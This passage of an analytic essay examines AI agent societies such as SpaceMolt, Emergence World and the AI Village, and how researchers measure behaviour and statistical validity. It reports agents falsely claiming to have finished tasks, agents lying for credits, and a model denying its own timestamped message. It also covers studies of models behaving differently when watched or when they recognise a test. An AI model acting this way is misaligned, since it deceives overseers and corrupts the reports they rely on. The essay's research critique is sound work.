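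The ban on asking was in force in early February but is gone from the copy dated 22 May. An agent should still ask only the playstyle question before it starts, but the instructions for play now include "Suggest next steps when you reach a decision point." SpaceMolt's release notes for 18 February describe new wording that encourages agents to "find their own path", but that note is about treating the sample mining trip as an example and doesn't mention asking for help.

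The rule banned only questions from the agent, so the owner could still speak first. Langworth was therefore right that people could coach their agents, and Ars Technica was right about the skill file, but PC Gamer interpreted the rule too broadly.

The change affects comparisons between agents from February and agents from the summer. When an agent suggests next steps, some owners will reply, so the change alone may well have increased human direction, even with the same models and owners.

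### Standing instructions, fleets and scripts

Standing instructions influence an agent more than an interruption does because the model gets them again in every session. They include the prompt that a "Ralph Wiggum" loop repeats and the personality file that many owners write for an OpenClaw agent. They can set limits as well as goals. ClawScan's 1 May review of the OpenClaw skill advised owners to decide in advance whether the agent may trade, fight and post in the game on its own.

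Owners with several agents often use a program to manage them. SpaceMolt's GitHub page lists two official programs, Admiral and Commander, but describes each in two ways. It describes Commander as an interface for "human-guided play" in one place and as an autonomous agent that needs only a mission in another. It also calls Admiral both an autonomous agent and a "fleet commander". So an outsider can't tell how closely anyone is guiding an agent just from knowing that it runs on Commander.

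A custom harness gives a person the most control over an agent, because its writer decides which choices reach the model. CoinAnole, an operator interviewed in June for SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026), noticed that basic goods were cheap in Voidborn space and in demand in Solarian space, and built a script to move them with two characters. A scout visits both stations to check prices, because the public market data can be misleading. For example, 100 items that seem to be on sale for 1 credit each may turn out to be one at 1 credit and 99 at 1,000. A hauler then carries the goods. A language model agent monitors the script and steps in only when it crashes or stalls.

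Most of the time, then, no language model is choosing this fleet's trades. But the model helped shape the tools. When the agent struggled with something, CoinAnole asked it what would make the task easier and built that. CoinAnole compared this to making "prostheses" for the game.

Brocktree, interviewed in July for SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026), ran about 200 agents until he paused the fleet to rebuild it. On a normal day, around 160 of them mined and 40 hauled cargo. Every item passed through one agent, Parallax, which had not left its station since the second day of the game. "Everything is decided by me," Brocktree said. He had tried several times to hand planning to an AI agent, but the number of things to consider almost always overwhelmed it. He also relies heavily on scripts, which cost less than running a model for every trip.

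For a time, when one of Brocktree's miners was attacked, the others nearby came to its defence. A pirate called AetherWraith exploited this and sank a quarter of the fleet in two hours. Someone watching the map might have taken the miners' behaviour for solidarity. The developers, in a note on the interview, present it as "clever emergent behavior", but Brocktree called it his "doctrine" and said he made all the decisions.

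Another operator, hiver, even restricted what his agents could know. SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* recounts that one of them had destroyed its own new cargo ship with the game's self-destruct command. He then disguised the command's name in his harness so that his agents could not find out what they were forbidden to use. If they never self-destruct again, that will be a result of his harness and not evidence that the model is cautious.

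A model can also keep tight control over individual ships. One of SpaceMolt's developers gave a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 the job of building and running a fleet of 154 ships, with no human operating it. The model wrote the fleet's code, reached eighth place on the game's wealth ranking and gave away 500,000 credits at a party for other agents. On the map, this fleet would look much like Brocktree's, with scores of ships under different names following a common plan, although Brocktree's plan came from a person.

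These cases show how widely people's use of agents varies, but they are a poor guide to what is typical. The developers chose whom to interview, and people with large or unusual fleets make better stories than someone who answered "miner" and left the agent to run. Determining how human input affects an agent's results requires controlled comparisons.

### What observers can see

In place of a game screen, SpaceMolt's home page, *The Crustacean Cosmos*, gives spectators a live map of the galaxy and links to pages for battles, the market, a ticker of events and the agents' forum. The community's Discord chat server carries much of the same news. Other worlds offer live video, such as Y Combinator's Minecraft stream on Twitch.

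PC Gamer printed about ten minutes of SpaceMolt's events. In that time, an agent called Dival jumped to one star system and then another, Lumen Shoal sold two units of copper ore for 10 credits, and Gethos wrote 0.1KB in its log. Viewers can learn from such a list what each agent did, but not what it was trying to achieve.

The feed has also become less detailed. On 11 February, SpaceMolt's developers added market trades but combined mining reports into summaries, at first every minute and later that day every five minutes. They also replaced notices of individual journeys with a periodic list of the systems where players were active. These changes made the feed easier to read, but people can no longer use it to follow one ship around the galaxy.

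Owners see much more of their own agents. The dashboard has shown an agent's ship, skills and Captain's Log since 13 February. Since 18 February it has also shown the agent's conversations, including private messages, so when two agents make a secret deal, both owners can read it.

The agent also gives its owner a running commentary in the program where it runs. Under the skill file, it should explain after each significant action what it did, why, and what it plans next, and it should never leave the owner looking at a "thinking" symbol for more than 30 seconds without an update. In Claude Code, it can also keep a status line at the bottom of the window with its credits, fuel, cargo and current plan. The agent writes all of this text, including the numbers.

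### Why an agent's log is not a record

The Captain's Log in SpaceMolt is entertaining to read, but it is the agent's own account of what it did and can be wrong. An agent can misread a reply from the server, describe a plan as though it had already carried it out, or leave out a failure. The skill file also asks agents to stay in character and celebrate their victories, which slants the log further.

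Agents also give inaccurate reports in more serious settings. *Agents of Chaos* found that agents often said they had completed requests when they had not. For example, they reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

On 2 March, SpaceMolt's developers introduced a better source, an action log that the server writes itself. It covers trades, fights, ship purchases, crafting and other events. An event involving two players goes into both of their histories, so comparing the two logs can expose a sale that never took place. The server also stores every battle tick by tick, and anyone can replay one.

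The action log records what an agent did, such as selling copper, but not why. To learn the reason, an observer has to rely on the agent's own words, which may not describe what actually produced the choice. When the log was introduced, the server kept its entries for only 30 days. The Captain's Log has no such time limit, so an agent's account of events can remain after the entries needed to check it are gone.

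By contrast, AetherWraith, the pirate who sank Brocktree's miners, sent no messages in five and a half months. The developers pieced together much of its campaign, along with some odd acts of kindness, from the wreckage it left behind. They had no explanation from AetherWraith of its motives, which also makes it hard to tell from the outside whether a model, a script or a person was choosing its targets.

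### Tools for inspecting and steering groups

Unlike spectators of SpaceMolt, researchers who run a closed world can stop it, as the Google DeepMind team could in its Minecraft run. With the right tools, they can also go back and change something.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool of this kind for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. A developer can browse the messages, return to an earlier point, edit what one agent wrote and let the team continue from there. In the earlier example from *Project Sid*, Abby promised Bob a pickaxe and then went exploring. With a tool like this, a researcher could change Abby's "Sure thing!" to a refusal and see whether Bob still set off for the mine. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researcher would need to run each version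 several times to get reasonable evidence of whether the promise made the difference.

Another approach is to divide an agent's behaviour into steps before the simulation starts. AgentSociety's *Agent Skills* describes a simulator that separates what an agent perceives, how it interprets this, what it intends, what it does and what it carries forward into later decisions. If an agent refuses to trade, a researcher can check whether it failed to notice the offer, misunderstood it or decided against it. However, the simulator imposes these stages, and the model might have reached its decision quite differently without them.

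Neither method transfers easily to a public game. SpaceMolt's administrators could not rewind the galaxy to test one message without undoing the work of everyone else's agents, and they don't have the prompts and harnesses that operators keep on their own machines.

### What administrators can change

Administrators have the most power over a world, and outsiders often can't see them use it. Langworth's private commands for giving out credits and moving players ran through a Discord bot. A pilot who received 10,000 credits this way would look as rich as one who had earned them by mining. The action log can help, but it shows an agent only its own history or its faction's, so a rival or a researcher would not learn from it where the credits came from.

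Until 11 February, the administrators' "broadcast" command sent messages only to outside observers, not to the players. Anyone who saw one of these messages and watched how the agents reacted would have been studying agents that had not received it.

Some of the game's automatic messages amount to coaching. Since 13 February, stations short of a resource have announced the shortage in their star system's chat, with the price they will pay and the exact commands for travelling there, docking and selling. An agent that delivers the resource may therefore have copied the commands rather than analysed the market.

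Administrators also step in when something breaks. In July a bug kept some players' earnings from being saved, and SpaceMolt's developers repaid the lost credits, this time leaving an entry in each player's action log. On the same day they gave the managers of the empires' stations a constant supply of money so that their orders would stay open. Anyone citing the markets' recovery as evidence that agents can sustain an economy would need to know about this funding.

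Changes to the rules are public, but there are so many that an observer can easily miss the one that explains a change in agents' behaviour. On 17 February the developers stopped letting agents repeat three exploration missions without limit. One of these had paid 4,000 credits each time for visiting two systems. The next day the developers added 105 new missions, rebuilt the combat system, introduced ship insurance and made depleted ore deposits grow back. If agents explored less and fought more that week, the cause might have been these changes rather than different models or new instructions from their owners.

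## How behaviour in a shared world is measured, and when a run counts as evidence

The server of a shared world can record every sale, message and death, so researchers rarely lack data on what the agents did. They still have to choose a measure of the behaviour they care about, such as cooperation or dishonesty, and judge whether running one world, or five, is enough to support a general claim about the agents.

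### What the common measures miss

Task success is the obvious measure for agents with a goal, and it works well when the server can check the result. With vaguer goals, the only evidence of success may be the agents' own reports. AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, where agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal for one to three weeks. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a campaign in which the goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents built a website for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. One of them, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that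 Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million people.

Survival is harder to misreport, because the server determines who is dead. But measuring survival rewards caution, so the Civ50 agents that hid in shelters could score well while building very little. Where death is permanent, as in Emergence World, each death also affects later measurements, because it leaves one fewer agent who could vote, trade or steal.

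For wealth, an average can hide the fact that one agent owns nearly everything. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when a single member of a large group owns everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of agents, xᵢ is the wealth of agent i and x̄ is the average wealth. Suppose five agents own 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 credits, an average of 400. The wealth gaps within the ten possible pairs add up to 4,000, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 8,000. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 400 = 20,000, so G = 8,000 / 20,000 = 0.4.

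This figure depends heavily on whom the researcher counts. Including a sixth agent that died with nothing raises G to 0.5. If one person operates the four poorer agents, that person owns 1,000 credits, the same as the rich agent's operator, and G between the two operators is 0. In SpaceMolt, where one person may run 200 players, inequality among players is a poor measure of inequality among people. G also depends on population size, because its highest possible value for n agents is (n − 1)/n, or 0.8 for five agents.

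To study conversation, researchers draw a network with a point for each agent and a line between any two that exchange messages. Density is the share of possible lines that exist. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so 18 pairs in contact give a density of 0.4. Other measures show whether the network splits into clusters and whether agents mostly contact others like themselves. The network leaves out the content of the messages, so researchers have to read them to tell friends from enemies who argue often.

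The interface also affects network measures. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on AI regulation. When they showed each agent ten recommended posts instead of five, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 54% to 57%.

Agents usually vote after reading each other's arguments, so their votes are less clear statements of preference than they look. In one AI Village game, some agents were secretly saboteurs, and the others tried to find them. An agent running on DeepSeek mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Someone who read only the tally would see that the agents agreed, but not that a mistake was behind the vote.

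Counts of broken rules need a denominator, such as the number of times agents met. Ten thefts in 50 meetings is a rate 100 times higher than ten thefts in 5,000. Researchers also have to decide whether to count failed attempts, and how to treat an act that the prompt both encourages and forbids, as Emergence World's prompt does with violence.

Agents act largely by writing, and they write far more than people can read, so researchers often have another language model label each message as, say, friendly or deceptive. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, shows that a model's judgements can differ greatly from another's. For a version published in September 2026, the auditors had six models judge whether each study's prompts steered the agents towards the expected result. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of the studies as free of steering, while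 Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73% as free of it.

A common check is Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels and corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the auditors used models to select papers, the models and human reviewers agreed on 97% of a sample, compared with the 67.3% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore 0.297/0.327, or 0.91, which is very high. For the labels about steering, kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, depending on the model. The models often labelled a personality description as steering, while human experts considered it a reasonable way to make agents differ. So good agreement on one kind of label doesn't guarantee good agreement on another, even within the same project.

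### Why fifty agents are not fifty observations

Suppose a fire destroys the food store in a town of ten agents, and seven of them steal food the next day. The thefts have a common cause, and some agents may have stolen only because they saw others do it, so the thefts shouldn't be counted as seven separate pieces of evidence that the model tends to steal. In another town with the same model and no fire, there might be no thefts.

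Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ (rho). At ρ = 0, two agents from the same world are no more alike than two from different worlds. At ρ = 1, all the agents in a world behave identically, and observing one is as good as observing them all. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which the resemblance increases the variance of an average:

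design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of agents per world. The formula comes from adding up the variances. If each agent's score has variance σ², the variance of the average of m agents contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by m². This simplifies to (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], and σ²/m is the variance for m independent agents.

If an experiment had 50 agents in five worlds of ten, and the correlation between agents in the same world (ρ) were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 agents would then carry about as much information as nine independent ones (50 / 5.5 ≈ 9). A margin of error calculated as if all 50 were independent would need to be about 2.3 times as wide (√5.5 ≈ 2.3).

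With ρ still at 0.5, other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Agents | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world of 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 worlds of 10 | 50 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 5 worlds of 100 | 500 | 50.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 worlds of 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18.2 |

Doubling the number of worlds doubles the information, while putting ten times as many agents in each world adds almost none. With five worlds and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between agents in the same world, adding agents can never yield more than the equivalent of ten independent observations.

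Researchers don't know ρ in advance, it differs between behaviours, and five worlds are too few to estimate it well. It is simpler to calculate one figure per world and treat each world as a single observation. Ye and colleagues do this, with 30 separate runs per condition. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes its statistical approach from older simulation research, which treats complete runs similarly.

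Repeating a whole world costs money. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, count cost among the method's main problems. Their example of a simple run has 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a model, each with 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. At the June 2025 prices of OpenAI's cheapest model, one run would cost $5 and 30 would cost $150. But agents in a game read far more than 100 tokens per call (SpaceMolt's tool descriptions alone take up about 8,500), and leading models charge much more per token. Cost is a large part of why the most elaborate worlds tend to have the fewest repeats.

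The cheapest way to compare models is to run one world for each, but this cannot separate the model's effect from chance. The observed difference has two parts:

difference between worlds = difference between models + difference in luck

Running one world per model gives a single difference in crime, with no way to tell how much of it is due to the models and how much to chance. Adding agents doesn't help, because the same chance events affect all the agents in a world. Even if the two models were identical, one world would almost certainly have more crime than the other, and each model would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the one with more. With three worlds per identical model, the chance that every one of model A's worlds would have more crime than every one of model B's is 1 in 20. With five worlds each, it is 1 in 252.

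Researchers can also put agents from both models in the same world, where they face the same fires and shortages. But then each model's agents react to the other's, so the result applies to that mixture of agents.

### Agents that know the experiment

Repeating a run accounts for chance, but it doesn't remove an error built into every run, however many times it is done. One possible source of such an error is the model's training data, which includes a great deal of social science.

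A dispute about the "naming game" shows how hard it is to tell whether agents developed a behaviour themselves or learned it in training. In this game, software pairs agents at random and each picks a word. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that whole populations of agents settled on one word without central direction, and called this a spontaneous social convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful word as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a known result.

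*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that the models had recognised a different game. When asked how many opponents there were, the models always described a single opponent rather than a population. If every pair stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would keep different words and the population would never agree. Small groups of agents that always used another word could also overturn an established convention. Populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned an established convention on their own, for a word that this model's populations tended to prefer.

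The reply is convincing about these reversals, because an agent following the textbook would have kept the established word. But the agents may still have learned how to match a partner from their training data.

Models recognise many other experiments. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models identified a study's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for older models in a pilot on fewer papers. The rate was about 84% for games of strategy and social dilemmas, but only 25% for open-ended agent societies. The lower rate is encouraging for simulated towns, although that category contained just ten studies.

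### Prompts, harnesses and updates

Sometimes the prompt leads agents to the expected result. One study in the audit tested whether agents would come to believe fake news the way people do, but the prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When the auditors repeated the experiment without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another study, agents sorted themselves into consistent sets of friends and enemies, as a classic theory predicts. When the auditors hid the labels "friend" and "enemy" and let agents work out the relationships from conversation, the share of consistent groups fell from 61% to 34%.

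The auditors repeated five studies. In one, the main pattern remained after the redesign, with a few agents still collecting far more friends than the others. The auditors had picked studies with known flaws and public code, so these repeats show how much a prompt can matter, but not how often published results depend on one.

The formatting of a prompt can change how agents behave, even when it doesn't hint at what they should do. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They described the same strategic, payoff-seeking character to the agents in different formats. With GPT-5.2, agents given a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given a paragraph. The format made a similar difference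 with Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), a smaller one with Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and almost none with DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point).

This is a serious problem for comparisons between models. Even with identical prompts, the gap in cooperation between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 would change by about 75 points depending on which format the researcher chose. It is also hard to guess which details matter. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game, for example, mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

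The early login failures in SpaceMolt over the word "token" were not evidence that the models were bad at space trading. A harness contains many details like this, and if its developers tested it mainly with one company's model, that model starts with an advantage. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each model with several harnesses. If they use only one, the result applies to the combination of model and harness.

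Software can also change during a run. A company may update a model without changing its name, or an administrator may change the world's rules, as SpaceMolt's developers do several times a day. If researchers test one model in May and another in June, they cannot tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the models or from changes made between the tests. Running both models at the same time, on fixed versions, avoids most of this problem.

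### Agents that know they are watched

People often behave differently when they know they are being observed, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports a similar shift in language models when the prompt describes them as being observed. The proposed name, "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", does not settle whether the models are aware of anything.

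*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public responses in a debate, which the other participants could see, with their off-the-record responses. Each agent had the same information and social position in both cases. When that position put it under pressure to agree with another participant, its public response often moved towards that participant's view. Off the record, it frequently discussed how it was weighing its priorities given the relationship. The difference appeared in the agent's positions, the similarity of the texts and its survey answers.

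The experiment shows that changing the audience alone can change what an agent writes. It does not show that the off-the-record response is the agent's real opinion, because the model wrote that response for a particular audience too.

Most worlds for agents are designed to have observers. SpaceMolt's skill file instructs agents to explain their actions to their owners, so its chat and logs come from agents that have been told about their observers. In a closed world, researchers could test whether mentioning observers changes behaviour by doing so in half of the runs and keeping everything else the same.

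### The case against simulated societies, and the defence

Many of these criticisms are older than language models. Since the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, in which simulated individuals follow simple rules and the researcher looks for patterns in the group. Critics complained that modellers often invented the rules and that different sets of rules could produce the same pattern. Language models make the individuals more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that using them may make the simulations harder to validate. Nobody can trace exactly why a model gave an answer, the same prompt can produce different answers, and models tend to reduce social groups to stereotypes.

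Of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to human raters or to another model. Using a model as the judge makes the test circular, and there is evidence that models favour their own output. Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to test the mechanism a simulation is supposed to explain. For instance, if a simulation is about how a recommendation algorithm affects users, its agents should share posts the way people do, and a realistic writing style does little to validate it.

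Simulated populations also have too little variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that models tend to act like an "average persona", which limits what researchers can conclude about societies where people differ. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* but acknowledge the same problem. They cite a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

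*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations of human groups. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, keep memories, act without being steered and be unaware of the study's purpose, and researchers should compare the results with data from real people. Only 14 of the 576 studies assessed met all six. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls on the field to agree on benchmarks and repeatable tests before expanding further.

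Anthis and colleagues think the problems can be solved and point to successful predictions. Across 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after a correction for measurement error. Ordinary people predicted 84%. In another project, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model, which predicted the person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues recommend such detailed prompts, and also suggest asking a model to predict behaviour as an outside expert instead of playing the person. They consider simulations already good enough for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm.

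These results are impressive, but they only cover how individuals answer questions. They are weak evidence that a thousand such agents, left to trade and argue for a month, would develop the way a human town does, because small errors can build up as agents react to each other. The post *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes an emerging consensus that models may never replace people in studies meant to discover something new about human behaviour.

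Another defence of simulation research is that every scientific method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. Ye and colleagues accept this, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for it, which simulation research still lacks. They would require modest checks of a study that only suggests a possibility, more of one that explains why something happens, and the most of one that recommends a policy.

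### Predicting people or learning about agents

Most of this debate is about using agents as stand-ins for people. But the builders of SpaceMolt and Emergence World mainly want to know how the agents themselves behave, and that changes which objections apply. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies that ask whether a particular group of machines shows a behaviour. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that such groups deserve study in their own right, much as biologists study a model organism.

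For this second aim, agents don't need to resemble people. If 50 agents on the same model all make the same choice, that makes a simulation of a human town less realistic, but it is useful to know for a company about to put 50 of them to work. Stereotypes and excessive politeness also count as results rather than errors. Researchers still need a comparison with the outside world, but with agents doing real jobs instead of with people.

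Objections about prior knowledge become weaker but still apply. An agent that has read about coordination games will bring that knowledge to real negotiations, so there is no reason to remove it. But an agent that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in a situation it does not recognise. An agent that behaves well because it is being watched may also behave differently in later work that nobody observes.

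When someone calls a behaviour spontaneous, the prompt may still have steered the agents toward it. It can be a good result that agents given a particular prompt formed a government, but the general claim that agents form governments needs evidence from prompts that never mention one.

The statistical objections apply in full whether the agents stand for people or only for themselves. In both cases, ten agents in one town share its history, labels can be unreliable, and a harness can favour one model. Najarro and colleagues likewise require results that can be compared across runs and do not depend on incidental choices in the software.

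Najarro and colleagues are more optimistic about explaining what happens in a group, because agents communicate in ordinary language and researchers can ask them about their behaviour. An incident in the AI Village is a reason for caution about relying on their answers. During the saboteur game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so, even after another agent produced the message with its time stamp. By the end of the day, other agents had begun to doubt the record.

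The number of runs a study needs depends on the kind of claim it is meant to support. A single run can prove that something is possible. For example, if one team of agents defeats Minecraft's dragon, then agents can do it. A claim about how often agents succeed needs many runs under the same conditions, and a claim about why they succeed needs further runs in which only the supposed cause changes.

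## Parallel worlds that differ in one condition

Researchers can build several copies of a simulated world and change one thing in each, such as the model or the food supply. Three studies from 2026 did this with a town, a social network and a grid with scarce food. They differ most in the number of runs per condition, with one published run for the town, five for the grid and up to ten for the social network.

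### Five towns and four models

Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in each of five copies of Emergence World. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The ten characters had the same names, roles, rules, tools and starting credits in every town, and each town was set to run for 15 days of real time.

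| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | None, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, within 7 days | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The crimes counted are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The totals come from the company's own blog post, also by Akkil and colleagues. In the Grok town, fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back in the same minute, and a little over an hour later a third agent, Flora, was stealing Anchor's credits. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents neglected to do what they needed to stay alive, so the low count isn't evidence of good order. In the Gemini town, everyone survived and the crimes continued to the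 last day.

The tool descriptions may have encouraged some of this behavior. They label punching, stealing and arson as criminal, but the arson description also reserves the act for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model inclined to role-play could take that as an invitation to play such a character.

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues class anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. All ten agents ran on the same model and shared its tendencies, so they may have agreed without much persuasion. Gizmodo reports that the Gemini agents rejected 27% of their 26 proposals. The GPT-5-mini agents made two proposals and never voted. The mixed town cast the most votes,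 about 55% of them in favour.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers used a language model to search 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checked each suspected lie against the records. Only 12 of the 28 suspected lies in the mixed town were confirmed, and some of the others were accurate reports of thefts.

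The Claude agents were probably not much more dishonest than the Grok agents. Making the same false claim to five other agents counted as five lies. The Claude agents told 18 lies in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while the Grok agents told about one a day before they all died.

Deaths also distort the economic results. Among surviving agents, the Gini coefficient of wealth was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. But the highest possible value is 0.67 for three agents, compared with 0.9 for ten. The mixed town had three survivors, so its wealth was close to the maximum concentration, and one agent must have owned nearly everything.

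### What happened to the agents in the mixed town

The main claim of the study is that an agent's alignment, meaning roughly how well it keeps to the rules and values its makers intended, depends partly on the population around it. Akkil and colleagues base this on how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one, as a share of all its actions:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
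|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The company's post describes Claude agents learning coercion from their neighbours. The 0.04% figure comes from a single episode involving one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules.

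Kade had a clean record over 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but nobody there had burned down its home, as someone did in the mixed town. Kade might have retaliated against arson in either town. The difference could also be due to chance. If an episode like this happened at random about once in 4,122 actions, the number Kade took in the mixed town, a stretch of 1,826 actions would pass without one 64% of the time. Researchers could test the retaliation explanation by staging a fire at Kade's home in an all-Claude town, since the platform lets them create such shocks.

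The drop for Grok is much larger and harder to attribute to one event. A population effect is plausible, because the agents in the all-Grok town answered one punch with another, and calmer neighbours would have stopped the retaliation. But the two percentages cover different characters. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The all-Grok figure averages all ten roles, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were both in the first evening's fights. A fairer comparison would follow the same three characters in both towns.

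Akkil and colleagues also argue that the rates depend on the model and not the role, but the three Gemini agents in the mixed town are evidence against this. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%, a thirteenfold range within the same model. Anchor had the lowest rate even though it was the conflict mediator, the character instructed to seek physical confrontations.

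Flora and Mira together committed 91% of the violations in the mixed town, so it is hard to say what the surrounding norm was. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' improvement to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere say the Claude agents lived among a majority that broke the rules. If the same population can explain both better and worse behaviour, researchers need to test the explanation by making a prediction in advance, such as which agents will change and in which direction.

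The counts are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, but the company's post lists 352 crimes. The rates by model are based on the lower figure. The breakdown lists 28 arsons for Flora, but the figure is 56 in another passage. The breakdown has 55 arsons for all the agents combined, so the 56 may be a total for the whole town.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain each other, but according to the company's post, the change came when seven agents died. Kade and Lovely were among the three survivors, so at least one of the two worst offenders was dead by then. Crime could have levelled off for that reason, even if the agents had not begun to restrain each other.

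All five towns received the same live news feed, so the feed cannot explain the differences between them. But the published runs only cover news from 29 March to 14 April, and agents that read headlines and search the internet might have behaved differently in another month.

A more serious limit is that Akkil and colleagues published figures for only one run of each configuration, though they ran each several times and report the same general pattern every time. The contrast between no crimes and 683 is so large that it would probably hold across runs, but we can't assume the same of Kade's three violations. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they describe their observations about the mixed town as illustrations, not causal findings.

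The claim is reasonable in its weaker form, that what an agent does depends on what others do to it. Kade's behaviour doesn't support the stronger version, that agents absorb their neighbours' values, because Kade stole only from agents that had harmed it and stopped stealing when the provocation ended.

Akkil and colleagues also chose cheaper models rather than each maker's strongest, because running ten agents for two weeks takes a lot of computing. They ran Grok in a form that does not reason in writing before it answers. They warn that flagship models might behave differently. Reports such as the one in Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented the results model by model, which can lead readers to treat them as a ranking. No later run with newer or stronger models appears to have come out by early December 2026.

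### Ten copies of one social network

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) instead repeated one world ten times. Their premise was that most published findings about agent societies come from a single run.

Each world had 50 agents, each with a persona (a description of an invented person) from a public collection called Nemotron-Personas. The agents had no task, no assigned roles and no list of people to meet. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. Each agent decided what to write in its own memory. All the worlds began with the same 50 personas and empty memories, so they could differ only through randomness in how a model picks its words and the resulting differences in timing.

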